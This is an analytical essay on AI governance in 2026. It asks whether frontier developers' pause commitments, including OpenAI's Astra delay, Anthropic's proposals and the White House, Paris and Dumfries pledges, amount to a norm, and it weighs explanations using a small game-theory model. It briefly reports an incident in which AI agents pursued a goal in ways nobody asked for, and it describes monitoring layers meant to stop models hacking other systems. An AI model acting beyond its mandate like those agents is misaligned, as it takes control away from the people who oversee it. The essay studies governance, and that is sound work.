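Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current version and covers monitoring, alignment and security throughout training. This sounds stricter, and it would fill the gap that the table shows, since the old framework barely covered the internal development of models below Critical.

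The rewrite also has to solve a problem that Astra created. Astra met Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, and most of the company's later top models presumably will too. Crossing the threshold can no longer serve as a warning, so the framework will depend on how OpenAI judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The European Code avoids this problem by requiring developers to define at least one tier that their models haven't reached.

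### What company leaders did, and what they asked of others

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal in ways nobody had asked for, and he feared that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

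Amodei thought the idea of a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were still too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study, so nobody could have used the time well. Current models do show those problems, so he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing, he meant that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He said this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

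Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its commitments and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that parts of this would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

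Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the call to slow down. In Simmons and Jo's terms, this is rhetorical support from the people whose support matters most, and it would have been surprising a year earlier. But it didn't commit any of them to stopping a particular model. The wording also made it easy to agree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August the leading developers had already settled on the mild word "pacing" and joined in a public letter on it, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

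OpenAI's own proposal came closer to the pause requirement. Lehane asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", and wrote that if developers couldn't meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth, safety should come first. He wanted developers to start on voluntary standards at once, Congress to pass mandatory rules based on what models can do, and other countries to adopt compatible rules. But he did not suggest where the shared threshold should lie or who would decide that a developer had reached it.

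In November Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps towards these principles. He still opposed a general pause, but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". The promise sounds sincere, but the condition for stopping is extremely remote. A pause clause is meant for cases where a developer's latest model lacks adequate safeguards, and a developer in that position could still believe that safe AI is possible in general.

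The next table separates what OpenAI and Anthropic did from what they wanted others to do.

| | Did itself | Asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped some training for two weeks, held back its largest run until 28 August, and extended its monitoring | Binding national rules, and shared standards for when to slow or stop |
| Anthropic | Gave outside evaluators employee-like access, and paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November | The same access at other companies, common limits on the pace of progress, and international agreements |

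Both companies put their own effort mainly into safeguards and checks, and asked for the more demanding limits to apply to everyone together. A company that sincerely believes stopping alone would only let someone worse take the lead should do this, but an insincere company would do it too, because calling for a rule that may never pass requires little of it. Lobbying records would help distinguish the two. Lehane, for instance, announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and admitted that the company had not endorsed some of them before.

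Amodei's "race to the top" relies on competition to spread good practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies "become much more interested". This is a plausible way for a norm to spread without anyone being punished. It probably works better for practices like publishing risk reports than for pauses. Recruits may admire a pause, but it can hurt a company far more than losing a few hires would.

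In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the recruits' reports may be misleading, since someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, so it pushes them to build more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety measures. He believes those measures fall far short of what is needed, so getting rivals to copy them doesn't justify pushing them to build more powerful AI. Amodei accepts that leading the field also speeds it up, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. They disagree mainly about how safe the best current practices are.

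### Three pledges

Developers also put their names, or at least their presence, to three joint documents between September and December.

| Pledge | Who | Threshold | Duty to stop | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Joint Commitment (29 September) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None | None stated | None |
| Paris Call (9 November) | Ten companies and six countries | No common risk limits | None reported | None reported |
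| Dumfries House Principles (4 December) | Contributors from several developers, governments and universities | None | None | None |

The White House agreement, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It sets out four layers of control: technical controls on the models, internal staff who monitor them, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews progress. Each layer provides some check on the others. If engineers weaken a control, the monitoring staff may notice, and if managers overrule those staff, an auditor can tell the board.

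None of the layers has a stated level of danger at which a company must stop. The closest language requires companies to give monitoring staff enough power to ensure that models don't hack into other systems. On a generous reading, this includes the power to halt a training run, but on a narrower one, staff only need the authority to fix the controls.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published for these commitments on 3 December. By 31 December each company must form its monitoring team, hire an auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

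Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and each company sets its own minimum standards. A company could still use those standards to create a duty to stop, by writing that it will halt any run that fails them, or it could promise only to review the failure.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which fits a norm that carries no penalty. He praised the developers' "self-policing" and opposes federal legislation that would add a penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the same event, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", although OpenAI had just described a month in which safety work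 delayed its research at great cost. If Huang is right, developers will never have to choose between a safe model and a fast release, and a pause clause has no purpose.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed in November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, as did France and Canada, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines. The alerts could matter for pausing, because other developers can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about, but the Call leaves each developer to decide how to respond.

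The Dumfries House Principles, the loosest of the three, grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the principle closest to pausing as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". It doesn't specify who must be prudent or what they must do, so in Jurkovich's terms it is a moral principle and nobody can be caught violating it. The principles come with some practical guidance, for example that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about their health or liberty. None of the reported guidance concerns stopping a model.

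It isn't even clear that anyone signed the principles, and a company that only helped draft them is less accountable for following them than one that promised to. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the publisher's own announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only contributors and says that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

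Thesis9 suggests that campaigners could still quote the principles back at a company that ignores them. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a specific point like the right to appeal to a human, but much less so for prudence, because a company that kept training a dangerous model would call its approach prudent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but said that companies couldn't keep acting as though they alone decided what happens.

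The older Seoul commitments were stricter about stopping than any of the 2026 pledges, because they included a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain. The 2026 pledges don't repeal this promise, and a developer may think it unnecessary to repeat. But one might have expected a promise to stop to appear again, since the pledges were written during the months when the leading companies were talking most about slowing down. The White House agreement instead adds oversight, which could make a future promise to pause easier to check.

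The leaders' language converged. Lehane wrote in September that confidence in safety must increasingly "set the pace" of AI progress. In December his colleague George Osborne welcomed the Dumfries principles, saying developers must ensure "safety sets the pace of progress". Amodei made much the same argument. This is close to what Stimmer calls norm recognition, since the leading companies now share a reason for slowing down but have not agreed on what that reason requires them to do.

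### Why one pause does not make a norm

Suppose an airline grounds one type of plane after an accident. It may believe that any airline should do this, or it may be worried about lawsuits and its own passengers. To learn whether there is a norm, we would check whether other airlines that fly the same plane grounded theirs too, explained why they didn't need to, or said nothing. We would also check whether anyone thought worse of the airlines that kept flying it.

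OpenAI's pause may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If so, OpenAI had no earlier practice to follow. The pause shows that a developer can follow a pause clause with a real model, at least for a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's competitors believe they are obliged to do.

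Anthropic responded in August by saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. This is a dispute about how the norm applies, because Anthropic argued that its safeguards were adequate, not that a developer with inadequate ones may carry on. By the reasoning that Finnemore and Sikkink apply to land mines, its explanation suggests that it thought somebody expected a pause. But that expectation may have come more from journalists and critics than from other developers, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to say that its own products were safe just after a rival had admitted to a serious problem.

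Amodei came closer in September to describing a shared duty. He wrote that it was "incumbent on every frontier AI company" to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them. This statement has an "ought" and a clearly defined group of actors, but it doesn't specify an act. OpenAI reacted to the incident by stopping some of its training, so one could read Amodei as saying that every company should do the same. But Anthropic itself responded by inviting in evaluators, and it kept releasing new models until the end of November.

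Anthropic's pause of 30 November somewhat strengthens the case for a norm. Two of the three leading developers had now held something back for safety within four months, and Anthropic's policy did not require it to. But OpenAI stopped training runs, while Anthropic stopped general releases. Anthropic may also have acted on its own judgment about its own models. A company can sincerely think that a pause is wise without thinking that it, or anyone else, would have done wrong by continuing.

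A developer would provide better evidence if it paused without having had an accident or made a promise, and explained that a company in its position had to. Criticism between competitors would be nearly as good. If Google DeepMind had criticised OpenAI for restarting its large run too soon, or if OpenAI had criticised a rival for training an equally capable model without comparable security, the critic would have been treating the pause as something developers owe each other. Developers' staff could provide similar evidence by refusing to work on a model until its safeguards were ready.

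We would also learn more from a longer pause. OpenAI held back its largest run for weeks, and no competitor is known to have overtaken it as a result. A developer that kept its model on hold for six months while a rival took its customers would show that the norm could outweigh a serious loss. If it ended the pause after a month, we would learn from whether other developers treated that decision as a failure or as good sense.

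Cybersecurity offers a fairly clean test of whether developers will knowingly accept a duty to stop. That summer, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, so neither company had a duty to stop if it built a model as capable of hacking as Astra. If one of them adopted such a threshold after seeing what OpenAI had given up because of its own, it would be accepting the duty with a good idea of the consequences.

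## Does vagueness explain which requirements spread?

The claim that a vague norm spread while its demanding core did not contains an explanation as well as a description. As an argument, the explanation has three parts:

1. Some requirements spread further than others.
2. The requirements that spread were the vague ones.
3. They spread because they were vague.

The last part doesn't follow from the other two. Even if every popular requirement were vague, companies might have accepted them because they took little work to meet or because governments asked for them.

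### Did the vague requirements spread?

Some requirements spread further than others, but the gap is small in the frameworks themselves and much wider in law and in what developers do. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, all but Cohere's had some condition for halting development or deployment. Three American states have passed laws that require a framework, but none of those laws requires a developer to hold back a model because it is dangerous. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause but kept publishing.

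It is harder to show that the requirements that spread were vague. The promise to publish a framework by February 2025 is one of the most exact in the Seoul commitments, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published one by December 2025, some of them after the deadline. The Seoul clause on stopping is categorical, but each company sets the thresholds that trigger it. All twenty companies signed that clause, but only as part of the whole document, so the signatures don't show whether its loose wording helped it spread.

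The frameworks companies later wrote for themselves are better evidence, because companies could leave out what they disliked. These frameworks give the vagueness explanation some support. Nvidia and Naver included conditions for halting but no capability thresholds, so a loose promise to stop was slightly more common than an exact statement of when to stop. Appointing an executive in charge of risk is easy to specify and costs little money, but Stelling and colleagues found that very few frameworks describe such a post. Only Anthropic's did so in detail, and the median score was zero.

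Other evidence counts against vagueness as the explanation. State legislators dropped bans on "unreasonable risk", a vague phrase, but kept exact deadlines and fines. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed a duty that depended on the vague word "adequate" and added several with deadlines that outsiders can check, such as publishing a discussion within 30 days of deciding that an internal model belongs in its risk reports.

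A narrower version of the explanation fits better. Perhaps companies accept exact wording when a promise is easy to keep and insist on loose wording when it could become burdensome. That would explain why the publication date is fixed while each company sets its own thresholds. But then the burden a requirement could impose explains much of the pattern, and vagueness is one way companies limit that burden.

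### Low cost

If cost explains the pattern, requirements that cost little to meet should spread whether their wording is exact or vague, and expensive ones should stall. The publishing requirement fits this explanation, and so does the history of the pause clause, which companies accepted when they were unlikely to have to use it. The exact deadlines in the state laws also fit, since meeting them takes only a few staff.

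Cost has to include loss of control as well as money, though. A risk officer's salary is trivial for a large developer, but an officer with real authority can obstruct the chief executive. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could be obstructive too. Counting lost control as a cost makes the explanation more plausible but also harder to refute. If we infer a requirement's cost from companies' refusal to adopt it, nothing could refute the explanation. We need to estimate the cost independently of how the companies responded, much as Downs and colleagues needed to estimate what states would have done without a treaty.

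OpenAI gave one such estimate for its new monitoring, which adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the activity it covers. It took on that expense without waiting for its competitors, so low cost can't explain everything that developers do for safety. However, a company that has just had a serious security incident may be even worse off if it does nothing.

### Decoupling

Decoupling means adopting a formal policy while practice stays largely separate from it. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations create departments, policies and programmes partly because society regards these as proper. Having them brings legitimacy and resources, even if they do nothing for the organisation's daily work.

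An organisation's formal policies sometimes get in the way of its work. Managers who enforced every policy strictly would disrupt that work, and close inspection would reveal how badly the policies fit it. So managers leave the details to professionals, avoid collecting embarrassing data, and describe goals as activities rather than results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals describe their goal as treating patients rather than curing them. Insiders and outsiders both assume good faith, and organisations in the same industry come to look alike on paper while behaving differently.

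Meyer and Rowan thought organizations could more easily adopt similar formal rules but behave differently when outsiders can't readily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is harder to prove that a school has produced a bad graduate. Judging the safety of an AI model is more like judging a graduate than inspecting a car, so the theory suggests that AI developers will have similar frameworks but behave differently.

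Decoupling overlaps with vagueness, because Meyer and Rowan list making goals "ambiguous or vacuous" among its techniques. But a company can also decouple from an exact policy. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied large American corporations that announced share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors and others were pressing companies to show that they had their managers under control. Some companies carried out the programmes, while others left them largely symbolic. The meaning of a share buyback is clear, so those companies did not rely on vague wording to avoid following through.

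The evidence on AI developers is mixed. OpenAI stopped work on Astra that fell short of its new security standards, as its framework required. This counts against a complete decoupling of policy from practice, although the slowdown was short and partial. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with its regular staff and to let them report breaches anonymously, which makes it somewhat harder to hide a gap between policy and practice. Few other frameworks provide much internal checking.

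A company can also decouple in the opposite direction by doing something without promising it, which leaves it free to stop later. Anthropic's pause of general releases in November 2026 went beyond what its written policy required, so someone who read only the policy would have underestimated what the company was willing to do.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a different gap, between means and ends, has become more common and more consequential. As outsiders demand more transparency, organisations increasingly carry out their policies, but the policies may have little connection to the goals they are meant to serve. Bromley and Powell expect this gap to produce ever more complicated internal structures and perpetual reform, and often to divert resources from the organisation's main goals.

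This describes safety frameworks fairly well. A developer can run every test and publish every report it promised without knowing how much it has reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI's framework set few requirements for the internal use of models below Critical, so OpenAI could have followed it fully and still had the Hugging Face incident. The frequent revisions also fit this description, though any company in such a fast-moving field would probably revise its policies often.

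The theory also suggests why pausing differs from testing and publishing. A model doesn't become more capable while its training is paused, so pausing clearly serves at least one of its purposes. Because a company can't easily pause without achieving something, pausing is a poor choice for one that mainly wants to look responsible.

### Dependence on rivals

Publishing burdens a company about equally whatever its rivals do, but a pause hurts it much more if they don't pause too. An example with invented numbers shows how much of the pattern this difference alone could produce.

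Suppose each of ten identical firms loses 1 unit of value by publishing a framework and gains 2, perhaps in goodwill from customers and governments. Each firm ends up 1 unit better off by publishing, whatever the others do, so all ten publish.

Pausing brings a firm 3, in accidents avoided and time to improve its safeguards. It costs 10 multiplied by the share of the firm's nine rivals that continue. If *k* rivals are pausing, the firm's net gain is

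3 − 10 × (9 − *k*)/9

and it gets 0 from carrying on.

| Rivals that pause | Cost of pausing | Net gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | −7.00 |
| 3 | 6.67 | −3.67 |
| 6 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| 7 | 2.22 | +0.78 |
| 9 | 0.00 | +3.00 |

A firm pauses only if at least seven of its nine rivals do. If all ten firms are pausing, each gains 3 and none wants to resume training. But if all ten are training, the first to stop loses 7, so none stops, even though every firm would be better off if they all did. Eight firms must stop together to start a pause, after which the other two gain by joining.

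One requirement spreads to all ten firms and the other to none. Vagueness plays no part in this result, because every firm knows exactly what publishing and pausing mean and can see what the others are doing.

The example is also consistent with a pause clause spreading and then failing. If a firm gains 2 in goodwill by promising to pause but would lose 7 by pausing alone, the promise is worth making only while the chance of having to keep it is below about 29 percent. Once the firm's models come close enough to a threshold, the chance rises above that level and the firm will want to withdraw the promise, even though the wording hasn't changed.

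Developers' explanations are consistent with this. Anthropic attributed its rewrite to a "collective action problem", and other companies' frameworks make some duties depend on what competitors do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories had direct experience of that pressure, but they may also prefer to believe that their companies have no choice.

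### What the ten firms leave out

The example's most important omission is that a developer that keeps training while its rivals pause might take their customers. If that made defecting alone worth 4, it would beat the 3 from pausing, and a pause by all ten firms would collapse. Each firm would then do better by defecting whatever the others did, like the players in Ostrom's game, and the firms would need penalties as well as assurances.

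The firms are also identical, unlike real developers. A pause would probably hurt OpenAI much more if Google DeepMind carried on than if Cohere did. Even when the firms are equal, a few holdouts can prevent a pause. If three of the ten would never stop, each of the others has at most six rivals that pause, but it needs seven to pause itself. Amodei made a similar point about China in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, arguing that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in democratic countries stopped.

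By September he thought that companies in democracies could slow down, but by no more than their lead over Chinese developers. That limit concerns the length of a pause, which the example leaves out. A firm may lose 2 from a short pause instead of 10, even if every rival continues. If it gains 3 from the pause, it will then pause alone. OpenAI's two-week pause in training could be such a case. OpenAI did not make the pause depend on what competitors did, either in the August post that announced it or in its September update.

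An accident can also change the result by raising the benefit of pausing. If the benefit rises from 3 to 6, a firm needs only four rivals to pause with it, rather than seven. The Hugging Face incident may have had this effect on OpenAI, which had insecure systems to repair, and to a lesser degree on everyone else. Dependence on rivals therefore predicts that when a developer does pause alone, the pause will be short or will follow a scare.

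### Why vagueness may still matter

Unlike the firms in the example, real developers often can't see whether their rivals have paused, so vague thresholds have a role that is missing from the original claim.

Suppose all nine rivals say that they have paused, but a firm thinks each of them is telling the truth with probability *q*. The expected share of rivals still training is 1 − *q*, so the firm's expected gain from pausing is

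3 − 10 × (1 − *q*)

which is positive only if *q* is greater than 0.7. If inspectors can check a clear threshold and the firm is 95 percent confident in each rival, it expects to gain 2.5 and keeps its model on hold. If everyone has a private definition of "severe risk" and its confidence falls to 60 percent, it expects to lose 1 and starts training again. It may do so even though every rival has in fact stopped.

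Anterola and colleagues make the related argument that when outsiders can't compare or audit real thresholds, a company with weak ones can claim to be about as careful as its competitors, who then feel pressure to match its pace. Anthropic makes the same connection in its policy's appendix on competitors. Its duties to delay depend on strong evidence about other developers, and it hopes they will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety.

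So vagueness may help to explain why the requirement to pause did not spread, rather than why the requirement to publish did. If so, exact thresholds would make a demanding norm easier to sustain. That fits Franck's view of clear rules better than the idea that vague norms spread easily.

Clear thresholds wouldn't be enough, since somebody also has to look inside the companies. Amodei proposed outside evaluators who, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this by itself, and within days Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies left limits on the pace of progress to joint action. The evaluator proposal was quite exact, more so than the limits, and the burden of adopting it depended far less on what rivals did. The more exact idea spread first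 here, but two companies are a tiny sample, and promising access is easier than providing it.

### Pressure from governments

Governments could have produced the same pattern even if vagueness played no part. Sixteen companies promised at a government-hosted summit to publish frameworks, and American states later made publication compulsory. By contrast, ABC News listed President Trump's resistance among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. If companies mostly do what governments ask, we should expect many to publish frameworks but few to pause.

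Some facts support this explanation. Every company on METR's list of frameworks signed the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later. The White House agreement of September 2026 also states no duty to stop, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Trump published it on the day he hosted representatives of the major American developers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their frameworks before Seoul, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have slowed Astra on official orders. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model.

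Fear of future rules can also put pressure on companies. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) recounts that within nine hours on 12 September, four leaders of rival companies endorsed a slower pace. Midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were urging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

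However, government pressure may not be a separate cause. Legislators in California and New York passed bills banning unsafe releases, then settled for transparency after companies had lobbied against the stricter bills. If officials asked for documents because companies would accept nothing more burdensome, then that burden shaped which requirements spread, by limiting what governments asked for.

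### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | What should spread | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Loosely worded requirements | More frameworks have conditions for halting than have capability thresholds | Publishing by a fixed date spread, while bans on "unreasonable risk" failed |
| Low cost | Whatever requires little money, delay or loss of control | Companies accepted pause clauses when a pause was unlikely | OpenAI took on expensive monitoring without waiting for its rivals |
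| Decoupling | Visible policies that need not change practice | Few frameworks provide for internal audit | OpenAI stopped some work on Astra, as its framework required |
| Dependence on rivals | Whatever pays off regardless of what others do | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and cited its competitors | Companies also opposed a ban that would have covered their rivals |
| Government pressure | Whatever governments ask for | No company outside the Seoul signatories is on METR's list | The first three frameworks came before the Seoul pledge |

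The ban in the fourth row comes from New York's first RAISE bill. It would have applied to every large developer that operated in the state, so a company that held back a dangerous model would not have lost New York customers to a careless competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still lobbied against the bill. They may have objected because the ban was vague, courts would have interpreted it, and one state can't restrain a developer that stays out of its market. But their opposition suggests that, besides worrying about competition from rivals, they disliked the burden itself or giving somebody else the final decision.

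Low burden and dependence on rivals together explain the most evidence. Low burden explains why companies published and why they promised pauses that seemed remote. Dependence on rivals explains why such promises became hard to keep and why company leaders now ask for limits that bind everyone. Vagueness is still useful as a secondary explanation, because it let companies with different intentions sign the same clause on stopping and makes a shared pause harder to verify. Decoupling is the hardest to assess because it concerns what companies do where outsiders can't see.

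### The missing evidence about motives

Several of these explanations predict the same public behaviour but give different private reasons for it. A company that expects to be undercut by its rivals and a company that never meant to stop would both publish a framework, sign a loose promise to halt, and later ask for government rules.

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) separates such reasons using 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. In firms under identical pressures, practice departed from policy in different ways and for different reasons. When the parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. At an AI developer, an outsider would struggle to tell whether executives were ignoring a framework on purpose or the security and research teams each assumed that the other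 was following it.

No comparable study of frontier developers has informed the debate, so commentators infer developers' motives from their interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leader has an obvious interest in a slower race, but it may also be the first to see the danger. Altman said the same week that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. A company gives up more by delaying a share sale than by endorsing an essay, so the delay is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, though companies delay share sales for many reasons.

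David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election tactic. But in the example of the ten firms, a firm that sincerely wants everybody to pause still refuses to go first, so such a refusal is weak evidence of bad faith.

Internal records would be more informative. Drafts of the Seoul commitments might show whether companies rejected a common threshold because it was exact or because it was low enough to affect them. Records of Anthropic's discussions before February 2026 might include estimates of how soon the old policy would have required a pause and how much the pause would have hurt the company. If its leaders expected a pause within months, they probably gave up the commitment because they foresaw that harm. If they expected no pause for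 years, it would be harder to tell their stated worry about competitors from a general wish for flexibility.
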